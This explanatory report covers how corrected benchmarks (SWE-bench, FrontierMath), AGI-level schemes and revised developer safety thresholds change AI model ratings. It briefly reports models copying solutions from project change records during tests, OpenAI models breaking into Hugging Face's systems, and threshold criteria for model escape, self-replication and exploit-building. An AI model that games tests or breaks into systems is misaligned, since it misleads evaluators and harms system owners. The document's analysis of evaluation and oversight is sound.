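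The correction also changes how much progress later models appear to have made. Claude Fable 5 scored 97.7% on the corrected version, which is 55 points above GPT-4's published score but only 41 points above its corrected one. Even the 41-point gap may overstate the progress, because the tasks and answers have been public since 2024 and Styles and Miller cannot tell how much training on them raised newer models' scores.

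### Faulty tests and leaked answers in SWE-bench

Researchers call this exposure "contamination". It raises scores, while tests that reject correct solutions lower them, so the two errors can partly cancel out. Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 problems without having seen the answers. The tests reject its correct solutions to 10 of these, but it has memorised the answers to 6 of the other 20, so it scores 76. If the benchmark's makers repair the tests but ignore the contamination, the score rises to 86, and the error grows from 4 points to 6.

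SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, has both problems. It takes reported bugs and other issues from 12 open-source Python projects and asks a model to fix them. The model sees the report and the code, but not the tests that decide whether its fix is correct. Some tests check that the problem is gone, and others check that the change didn't break anything else. The tests came from the original programmers' fixes, so some reject solutions that differ from the original in irrelevant ways.

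OpenAI tried to remove these faults in 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Many AI companies then used this set to report progress.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description did not mention. One test, for example, imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the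 tests checked for features that the description did not mention. For one problem, the tests covered three bugs in a mathematical function, but the description mentioned only one.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, so it covers about 82 of them, or 16% of the full set. If all 82 were impossible and the other 418 were sound, the highest possible score would be about 84%, not far above the best model's 80.9%.

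But contamination can help a model pass a faulty test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not mention. The model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes, so it could pass a test that a capable programmer who hadn't seen them would probably fail.

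OpenAI also used GPT-5 to probe three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized benchmark content. Each model reproduced either the original fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. This is strong evidence of exposure to the benchmark, but it doesn't show how many points each model gained from it. OpenAI did not publish scores with the contamination removed.

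The audit was also better suited to finding faults that lower scores, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed. Models are more likely to pass problems whose tests accept wrong solutions. Xiao and Cai cite *UTBoost*, an earlier study that added tests to SWE-bench and exposed incorrect fixes the benchmark had accepted.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and did not issue a corrected edition, so the old scores neither rose nor fell. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, Scale AI released this harder test with 731 public tasks in four programming languages.

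OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which two groups then reviewed. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). As with Verified, many tests were too strict or checked for things the instructions left out. Others let incomplete fixes pass, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

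Models can pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and at 80.3% the leading model passed about 587 tasks. Excluding the 200 broken tasks leaves only 531, so the model must have passed at least 56 of the broken ones. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, the minimum is 105. Some of those passes may be correct solutions that happened to satisfy a strict test, and others may be incomplete fixes. Repairing the benchmark could therefore raise some models' scores and lower others'.

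The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that, during the test, some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Removing benchmark problems from the training data would not prevent this, because a model can copy a solution it never saw in training.

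### What Epoch AI corrected in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Problems in Tiers 1–3 often take a specialist hours, and those in Tier 4 are harder. The original set had 350 problems, 50 of them in Tier 4.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two smaller corrections that Epoch AI had made to Tier 4 in January 2026. For one problem, the grader was wrong, so Epoch AI regraded the old solutions and gave credit to GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2. For the other, the problem statement was wrong, so Epoch AI had to run models again, and it reran only those that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Two of the GPT-5.2 configurations solved the corrected problem. Scores were based on the 48 of 50 problems in the private set, so each problem was worth about two percentage points.

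The second version of FrontierMath, from June 2026, was a much larger revision. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the revision corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set, leaving 338. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical and reports that scores are higher across the board, with similar rankings.

Few published comparisons cover the same model on both versions. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), by the marketing and consulting firm Digital Applied, compiles some from secondary sources. It reports that GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rises from about 35.4% to 72.5%, and that the score of a Google system called AI co-mathematician rises from 48% to about 75.6%. The Google system's two scores are less comparable because it took the original test without the computing limits that applied to the other models.

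Digital Applied attributes most of GPT-5.5's gain to the corrections, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. The model's earlier score of 35.4% corresponds to 17 of the 48 private problems. Epoch AI corrected 12 problems in Tier 4 and removed 7. Suppose all 19 were private, GPT-5.5 had failed every one, and it then solved all 12 corrected problems. It would have 29 right answers out of 41, or 70.7%, still slightly below the reported 72.5%. The real effect was probably smaller, and the rest of the gain may come from different settings or from chance in a new run. The reported margin of error on the 72.5% score is about seven points.

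FrontierMath also allows a rough check for contamination. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to many of its problems and solutions, but Epoch AI withholds some. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those OpenAI could not. In Tiers 1–3, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the results don't clearly show that access helped, but the samples are too small to rule it out.

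### Do corrections change who is ahead?

A large correction can raise scores without changing the ranking. Suppose an answer key is wrong for 20% of problems, and the errors are unrelated to which problems a model can solve. Models that correctly solve 90% and 60% of the problems will then score about 72% and 48%. Correcting the key adds about 18 points to the better model's score and 12 to the other's.

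The models' order can change when a fault affects some models more than others. In Xiao and Cai's rescoring of ConditionalQA, Gemma fell from second place to third because it had more missing answers than Luna. The order also changed on LegalBench SARA, but this means little because the three models were originally only one right answer apart.

In 2019, researchers led by Benjamin Recht collected new test images for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs for testing image recognition. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models scored lower on the new images, but their ranking stayed largely the same. Because the researchers used new images rather than correcting the original test, the models had to be run again.

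Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested whether repairing a benchmark changes how language models rank. They ran 23 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters on four tests of common sense and on a reworked version of each. Earlier researchers had made two of the reworked versions by filtering out problematic questions and the other two by paraphrasing the originals. Gevers and Daelemans compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

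Three of the four revisions largely preserved the order of the models. The exception was WinoWhat, which paraphrases WinoGrande, a test in which the model works out what an ambiguous word refers to. WinoWhat scores correlated less strongly with scores on WinoGrande and the other common-sense tests. The paraphrasing may have removed clues that some models relied on or changed what the questions measure.

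To see whether the revised tests were more useful, Gevers and Daelemans also ran the models on eight other tasks, such as understanding indirect requests and tracking what a character falsely believes. If a revised test measured common sense better, its ranking of the models should have predicted performance on these tasks more accurately, but none of the four reliably did so. WinoWhat was much worse than the original WinoGrande at predicting performance on the false-belief task, with a correlation of 0.351 compared with 0.883. For the other three pairs of original and revised tests, the average correlations with accuracy across the eight tasks differed by less than 0.01.

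The result is less reassuring for comparing leading models with close scores, because a few corrected questions could easily reverse the order of two models that are only a point or two apart. The 23 models in the study range from weak to fairly strong, and it would take a large change in scores to put a model with 1 billion parameters ahead of one with 70 billion. The newest models in the study date from 2024.

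The rule for combining results can matter more than errors in individual questions. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines two benchmarks, GSO and SWE-fficiency, that test whether an agent can make existing software run faster. Eight systems appear on both leaderboards, and 9 of the 28 possible pairs are ranked in opposite order. The system based on GPT-5 is seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency.

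GSO counts the tasks on which a system's code is correct and at least as fast as an expert's solution. SWE-fficiency gives partial credit. It divides the system's speedup on each task $i$ by the expert's to get a ratio $r_i$, and then takes the harmonic mean over its $N = 498$ tasks:

$$\text{score} = \frac{N}{\sum_i 1/\max(r_i,\,0.001)}$$

A system that matches the expert on every task scores 1. If its ratio on one task falls to the minimum of 0.001, that task adds 1,000 to the denominator and the score drops to 0.33. In the real results, the worst ten tasks account for 58.5% to 82.8% of each system's denominator.

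Chen and colleagues kept the systems' outputs the same and raised the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5, so that one bad task would lower a system's score less. Six of the eight systems changed rank. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from first to third, and Claude Opus 4.6 rose from third to first. Unlike a wrong answer key, neither minimum is an error. A user who cannot tolerate occasional severe failures may prefer the original minimum, while someone interested in typical performance would probably prefer the higher one.

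## Which models changed place when AGI level schemes were revised?

No model changed level when Google DeepMind revised its "Levels of AGI" scheme in September 2025. The revision renamed one level. But a model's rating can differ greatly between schemes, because their designers compare it with different groups of people and combine its results in different ways.

### How the Levels of AGI work

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) rates a system's performance and generality separately. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people, on a scale from Emerging to Superhuman. Generality is the range of tasks on which it performs that well. A narrow system does one task or a clearly defined set of tasks, while a general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

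The scheme rates a system's performance separately from its generality. It places the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo at Level 4, the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but only as narrow systems. It places ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini at Level 1 as general systems, or "Emerging AGI".

A general system gets the highest level it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so the models were Emerging overall. The researchers call their placements approximate and say that an unambiguous classification would need a standard benchmark, which they do not supply.

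It also leaves open how many tasks count as "most". One passage requires a system to pass the majority of a future benchmark. In another, Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high, though probably not 100%, and they mention 90% only as an example of a rule they hesitate to adopt. A system that is Competent at 70% of the tasks would be a Competent AGI under a simple majority rule but still Emerging under a 90% rule, so the choice of threshold could change its rating without any new testing.

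The "living benchmark" that Morris and colleagues propose would also keep changing. Nobody can list every task that a general intelligence could do, so the benchmark would include a procedure for generating and agreeing on new ones. It would cover language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social skills, creativity and the ability to learn, and would probably include open-ended tasks that people have to judge. A system that passed most of the tasks at a given level, including those the testers had added, would hold that level "for practical purposes". Morris and colleagues argue that at some point any undiscovered failures would be too specialised or unusual to matter.

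They also write that, to show a system has not reached a level, testers need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. This is hard to reconcile with the majority rule, under which a few such tasks would make no difference. It is also unclear whether any system could finally pass a test that keeps growing, and the test's owners would need a policy for old placements. A system might be rated Competent in January and Emerging in June because testers had added tasks, and they don't say whether the January placement would still count.

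### Old placements under a new date

The June 2024 version calls Level 4 "Virtuoso", and the September 2025 version calls it "Exceptional". The criterion is still the 99th percentile, so only the label for Deep Blue and AlphaGo changed, from "Virtuoso Narrow AI" to "Exceptional Narrow AI".

The 2025 version still rates ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 as Emerging and dates that rating to September 2023. The table also includes Gemini, which Google launched in December 2023, so the table is slightly newer than the date in the text. A reader could easily take "not yet achieved" next to the higher general levels as a verdict on the models of 2025. The ratings don't cover GPT-5, which OpenAI had released a month before this version appeared.

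Later writers have extended the placements further. In a note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, from April 2025, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel write that Morris and colleagues put "ChatGPT4.5 and Bard" at Level 1. The 2024 paper cannot have rated GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. It lists ChatGPT without a version number, so "4.5" may be a slip. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also write that, on the Levels of AGI account, systems of about 2024 reach only Emerging. That may well have been true, but the paper explicitly rates models as of September 2023.

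Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate generality, on their own scale from 0 to 5. They give both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a 3, the level for systems that work across several domains. Claude is one level higher on their other three scales (autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity). Efficacy depends partly on where a system operates. An agent with limited powers rates 1 in a simulation and 3 in the physical world, so connecting it to a robot would raise its rating by two levels.

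The introduction of the Levels of AGI probably changed the standing of language models more than any later revision did. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that GPT-4, Bard, Llama 2 and Claude were already AGI because they could discuss many topics and do many kinds of tasks. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality was crucial but objected that a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably doesn't perform well enough. They classed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition as Emerging AGI, the lowest of their five AI levels, and OpenAI's definition, which requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, as Virtuoso AGI. Switching from the first definition to the second can therefore change a model's status from AGI to three levels short of AGI.

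### Compared with whom?

Levels of AGI compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, these are adults who are literate and fluent in English, but not necessarily professional writers.

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, uses a different comparison group. Its baseline is a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, so it includes people who are bad at the task. Three of the Levels of AGI authors, including Meredith Ringel Morris and Shane Legg, also worked on the framework.

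An invented example shows how much this can matter. A model scores 65 on a test. Skilled adults average 70, with a standard deviation of 10, and the general sample averages 40, with a standard deviation of 15. The model's distance from each average, in standard deviations, is

$$z_{\text{skilled}} = \frac{65-70}{10} = -0.5, \qquad z_{\text{general}} = \frac{65-40}{15} \approx 1.67$$

If scores in both groups are normally distributed, the model outperforms about 31% of skilled adults and 95% of the general sample. Under the percentile criteria of the Levels of AGI, it would rate below Competent on this task when compared with skilled adults, but Expert when compared with the general sample. An Expert rating would require a score of about 83 among skilled adults and 59 among the general sample.

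The comparison group also affects how large an improvement looks. If a new version of the model scores 70, it rises from the 31st to the 50th percentile of skilled adults, but only from the 95th to the 98th percentile of the general sample.

Even within the Levels of AGI, the comparison group is not entirely consistent. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it produces better images than most people can draw. But the scheme's rule is to compare a system with people skilled at the task, and most people are not skilled at drawing. DALL-E 2 might well have placed lower against trained illustrators. Morris and colleagues also suggest that it may be only Competent in practice, because most users don't know how to write the prompts that get the best results.

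A system's level also depends on what tools the human comparison group has. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the group should have tools, including AI tools. For example, they say testers should probably compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. If the group is allowed such tools, an unchanged system could fall to a lower level as the tools improve.

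### Ten results in place of one level

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes testing a system on ten faculties and reporting the results side by side, without assigning levels. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

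The testers run the system on a range of tasks for each faculty, preferably private ones that an independent party has checked. They give the same tasks to the human sample and calculate what percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. The paper describes three possible patterns. A system below the human median on at least one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half the sample on each one. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but the authors would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

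The three profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems, so the framework has not yet re-rated any real model. It also can't be applied properly until better tests exist. According to the paper, there are large gaps in the available benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

A profile avoids having to combine uneven results into one rating, which every single-level scheme must do. Suppose a system outperforms 95% of people on nine faculties and 40% on the tenth. Under the percentile bars from Levels of AGI, it is Expert if the rating is based on most faculties, Competent if it is based on the average (89.5), and below Competent if it is based on the worst result.

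### How adding a test changes the rating

The rule for combining results also determines how adding a test can change a system's level. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes grouping test batteries into families, such as reasoning, memory and tool use. A system's score in a family is its lowest score on any battery in that family, and the system reaches a level only if it meets that level's threshold in every family.

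Under this rule, an added battery can never raise a rating. Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be a system's scores on the existing batteries, with minimum $m$ and average $\bar{s}$, and let $s_{n+1}$ be its score on the new one. Then

$$\min(s_1, \dots, s_n, s_{n+1}) = \min(m, s_{n+1}) \le m$$

$$\frac{n\bar{s} + s_{n+1}}{n+1} - \bar{s} = \frac{s_{n+1} - \bar{s}}{n+1}$$

The first line shows that the worst result can only stay the same or fall. The second shows that an average rises if the new score is above the old average and falls if it is below. Adding a new family to Chojecki's scheme has the same one-way effect as adding a battery, because the system then has one more threshold to meet.

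Under a majority rule, adding a battery can also move a system up or down. A system that passes 5 of 10 batteries moves up if it passes an eleventh, because 6 of 11 is a majority. If a system passes 5 of 9 and then fails a tenth, it has only half and moves down.

These results apply only to adding tests. Under the worst-result rule, a rating can still rise if testers remove a battery or correct a faulty one. Under the other two rules, whether a rating rises or falls depends on which tests they add. If they mostly add tasks because current models fail them, ratings will tend to fall under all three rules.

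One advantage of the worst-result rule is that duplicate tests don't change the result. If a system scores 90 on one battery and 50 on another, its average is 70. Adding an exact copy of the first battery raises the average to about 77 without providing any new information about the system, while the minimum stays at 50.

But the minimum is sensitive to chance. Suppose a model can answer 80% of the questions in every area, and the testers use ten batteries of 100 questions each. Each score has a standard error of 4 points, so the lowest of the ten will be about 74 on average. With 20 batteries it will be about 72 or 73. The rating falls as testers add batteries, even though the model is equally good in every area. Chojecki wants a level to hold up under small changes to the batteries. That requirement guards against lucky passes, but it doesn't prevent the rating from falling as batteries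 are added.

The paper's scale runs from AAI-0 to AAI-4 (AAI stands for "autonomous AI"), with the top level labeled "AGI". To reach that level, a system must improve itself over time without help. A model with fixed parameters, in software that never changes, therefore couldn't qualify however high its scores. The paper contains no data, so it does not show where any existing model would stand.

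### GPT-4 and GPT-5 on a scale from 2025

*A Definition of AGI* rated GPT-4 about two and a half years after the model's release. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57% on its scale, which runs to 100%. These totals appear in both the third version of the paper, from December 2025, and on the paper's website.

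The scale comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which most major IQ tests follow. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. The scale covers ten broad abilities, each measured with tests adapted from human ones and worth 10 of the 100 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
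|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's score of 57% means that it earned 57% of the available points, not that it outperformed 57% of adults. This is one reason why the scores can't be converted into the Levels of AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* criticises existing attempts to measure such progress, citing *A Definition of AGI* as an example, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance and not covering the full breadth of human cognition. Speed is worth 10 points in *A Definition of AGI*, while the DeepMind framework measures it separately from its ten faculties.

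The parts of each ability have unequal weights. Speech recognition, for example, is worth 4 points and a sense of rhythm 1. An improvement can also be missing from one score because it is counted under another. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both get full marks for working memory with text, although GPT-5 handles long documents much better. That improvement appears under reading.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, objects that much of the scale is at its authors' discretion. They chose how to adapt the human tests, how to weight the abilities, how to combine the results and what kind of memory a system may use. The list of abilities, however, was not invented to reach a verdict on AI, which helps keep the standard stable. The choice about memory could matter for the two zeros in long-term memory storage. The tests include recalling a person's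 name the next day, so the same model might earn some of those points with a harness that saves notes between conversations.

Doubling the weight of long-term memory storage in the published figures, and dividing by the new maximum of 110, lowers GPT-4 from 27% to 25% and GPT-5 from 57% to 52%. Leaving out vision and hearing instead raises the original scores to 34% and 59%. No choice of weights for the ten abilities can put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 does at least as well on every one. But the distance from 100% depends heavily on the weights. GPT-5 would score 100% if only mathematics counted and 0% if only memory storage did.

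The equal weights are meant "to prioritize breadth" and cover the major areas of cognition. This partly answers the objection, since a model can't get a high total by excelling at two or three things. But it doesn't justify adding up the points, because a system that couldn't store any new long-term memories could still score 90%.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses this problem. It argues that in people, an extreme deficiency in one ability usually impairs functioning as a whole, and that the same principle should apply to AI. The paper recalculates models' scores with a range of exponents that control how results are combined. The standard way to do this is with a power mean. If $s_i$ is the share of the points earned for ability $i$, from 0 to 1, the score is

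$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and smaller values of $p$ penalise low scores more. With $p = 0.5$, the figures in the table give about 15% for GPT-4 and 49% for GPT-5. As $p$ approaches 0, both scores fall to 0, because neither model has any points for memory storage. That seems too harsh for a measure of progress, since it would hide all of GPT-5's gains over GPT-4. But the ordinary average probably understates how much a missing ability limits a system.

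A popular reading of the 57% score is that "we're already halfway to AGI". Khoja and Hiscott (2025) say in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that the framework suggests this, and they expect the rest to take mostly ordinary research and engineering. Adam Khoja co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, but the article gives his own opinions. Their forecast may be right, but the score can't establish it. *A Definition of AGI* gives the abilities equal weights for the sake of breadth, not because each takes the same effort to build.

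The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi* makes a more basic objection, which changing the scale's weights could not address. It describes a language model that made a change as instructed and then, when asked, said the change was a terrible idea. The post compares this to a hairdresser who gives you the haircut you asked for and then tells you it looks awful. It argues that such behaviour shows language models lack something most people have, but concedes that nobody has a precise definition of what is missing. Test makers therefore couldn't yet add it to the scale as an eleventh ability.

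## What happens to earlier ratings when developers rewrite their safety thresholds?

When a model crosses a capability threshold in a safety policy, its developer may have to add safeguards, delay a release or stop training, whereas reaching an AGI level has no practical consequences for the developer. The developer that would face these requirements also writes the threshold, tests the model and decides whether the model has crossed it.

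Responding to a suspected high risk rating can disrupt work for both the developer and its customers. In August 2026, OpenAI suspected that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in its policy. Other OpenAI models had recently broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to both events, which included a two-week pause in some of its training and new monitoring. It estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

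OpenAI rewrote its levels in April 2025 and did not convert the ratings it had already published.

### The end of Low and Medium

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) has four risk levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical) and four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. OpenAI planned to rate each model twice in every category, before and after safety measures. It could release a model only if the second rating was Medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was High or lower. OpenAI (2024) included these rules in the system card, or safety report, for its o1 model.

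OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps only the High and Critical levels. A High model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI explained that Low and Medium had played no operational part in its safety work. Medium had been the highest rating at which it could release a model, but the same rules applied to Low and Medium models.

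The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepts that every decent model was at least Medium by then, but he found the lower levels useful for thinking about how close a model was to being dangerous. For example, OpenAI's system card of January 2025 rated o3-mini Low for cybersecurity and Medium in the other three categories, making it the first OpenAI model to reach Medium for autonomy. Under the 2025 scheme, readers could not have seen that rise from Low to Medium, because both levels are below High.

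OpenAI came closest to converting the old ratings in its 2025 framework, where it wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. This implies that o3-mini was below High in those areas. Its autonomy rating is harder to translate because OpenAI split that category into three: AI self-improvement, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication. AI self-improvement has High and Critical levels, while the other two became "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies without assigning levels. A model could get the old Medium rating either by acquiring resources or by completing simple coding tasks, so the rating does not clearly match any one of the new categories. The persuasion rating has no equivalent in the 2025 framework.

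The meaning of "High" also changed. Suppose a model could help a beginner make a known biological weapon but reliably refuses to do so. Under the 2023 rules, it might be High before safety measures and Medium after them, and OpenAI could release it. Under the 2025 rules, it is High with or without safeguards, and OpenAI can release it if it decides that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 Sol with a High cybersecurity rating is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a laxer release rule.

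The new rule is less definite, though. In 2023, OpenAI planned to run the same tests on the protected model and compare the result with a written level. In 2025, it asked an internal Safety Advisory Group to judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and left the final decision to the company's leadership.

OpenAI provides for reassessing existing models in some situations, such as when it lets customers fine-tune a model or releases the model's parameters. Its examples do not include a change in thresholds.

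### Thresholds that rose and fell

The 2025 revision made the top cybersecurity level easier to reach. In 2023, a model counted as Critical if, without human help, it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in all software projects. Nobody could realistically test for that. The 2025 version requires the same ability only for "many hardened real-world critical systems". In both versions, a model can also qualify by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

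The biology thresholds moved in both directions. Under OpenAI's 2023 text, a model was Critical if it enabled anyone to create a known CBRN threat. Under the 2025 text, a model is High if it enables people with basic technical training to create a known biological or chemical threat, and no Critical condition covers helping people with less training. OpenAI also dropped the condition that rated a model High for helping an expert develop a new threat, even if the threat was not highly dangerous.

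For the High biology level, the 2025 version tells testers to measure how much a model helps compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Without a fixed date, each generation of chatbots could become part of the "existing resources" used to judge the next, and a model would have to offer more and more help to reach the same level.

The top level for autonomy became harder to reach. Under the 2023 version, a model is Critical if it can survive and replicate in the outside world with minimal instruction, escape from its developer's systems, or do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and validating a way to double computing efficiency. The 2025 top level for self-improvement requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI's example of such progress is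 a jump like the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks. Replication and escape no longer lead to a level, because OpenAI considered its understanding of those threats too immature.

OpenAI removed persuasion for a different reason, arguing that it did not fit the new criteria for tracked risks and often needed solutions across society. OpenAI now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported the change under a headline about OpenAI no longer treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. In 2023, OpenAI had written that a model with High persuasive ability could dramatically affect elections. A society may not be able to undo that kind of harm. OpenAI's usage rules still prohibited political manipulation, but a model could no longer reach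 a threshold under this policy by becoming more persuasive.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally used AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to classify models. In September 2023, a model was ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or if it showed low-level autonomous abilities. Anthropic considered its models at the time to be ASL-2.

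In October 2024, Anthropic redefined "ASL-3" as a set of safeguards and used separate capability thresholds to determine when it had to apply them. The old ratings carried over, because Anthropic stated that all its current models operated under the ASL-2 safeguards. But "this model is ASL-2" now described how Anthropic protected the model, whereas before it had described the model itself. Anthropic also turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint that would prompt further testing but not automatically require stronger safeguards.

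Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, uses "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes precautions. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had removed persuasion, much the same risk, from its own policy five months earlier.

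| Level | Earlier threshold | Later threshold | Affected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI autonomy, Medium | Acquires resources through varied chains of actions, or does simple coding tasks | No Medium level; three separate categories | o3-mini (Medium); no official conversion |
| OpenAI persuasion, Medium | As persuasive as typical human-written content | No category | o3-mini (Medium); no official conversion |
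| OpenAI CBRN, Medium | Helps experts create a known threat | No Medium level; nuclear and radiological threats become a Research Category | o3-mini (Medium); no official conversion |
| OpenAI cybersecurity, Critical | Exploits unknown flaws in all software projects, or devises new attacks on hardened targets | Exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devises new attacks on hardened targets | GPT-6 Astra (Critical under the later version); no official rating under the earlier one |
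| Anthropic ASL-3 | A class of models | A set of safeguards with separate capability thresholds | Earlier Claude models; ASL-2 carried over with a new meaning |
| Google DeepMind harmful manipulation | No level | Could substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations | Earlier Gemini models, which predate the level |

### When the tests no longer rule out a danger

A low score on a suitable test can be evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A perfect score provides no such evidence, but it also doesn't prove that the model could do harm in the real world. The developer can then treat the level as reached, build a harder test or rely on expert judgement.

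Anthropic took the first option in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. Unlike with earlier models, it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it had not determined that the model had done so.

OpenAI initially did the same with Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level. Before settling on a rating, it restricted the model's access to networks and tools, extended its monitoring and paused internal work that did not meet the new security requirements.

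OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra had seen test material in training, so it built a harder test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. The flaws were in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra managed to run its own code on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it used fewer tokens (units of text). It also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

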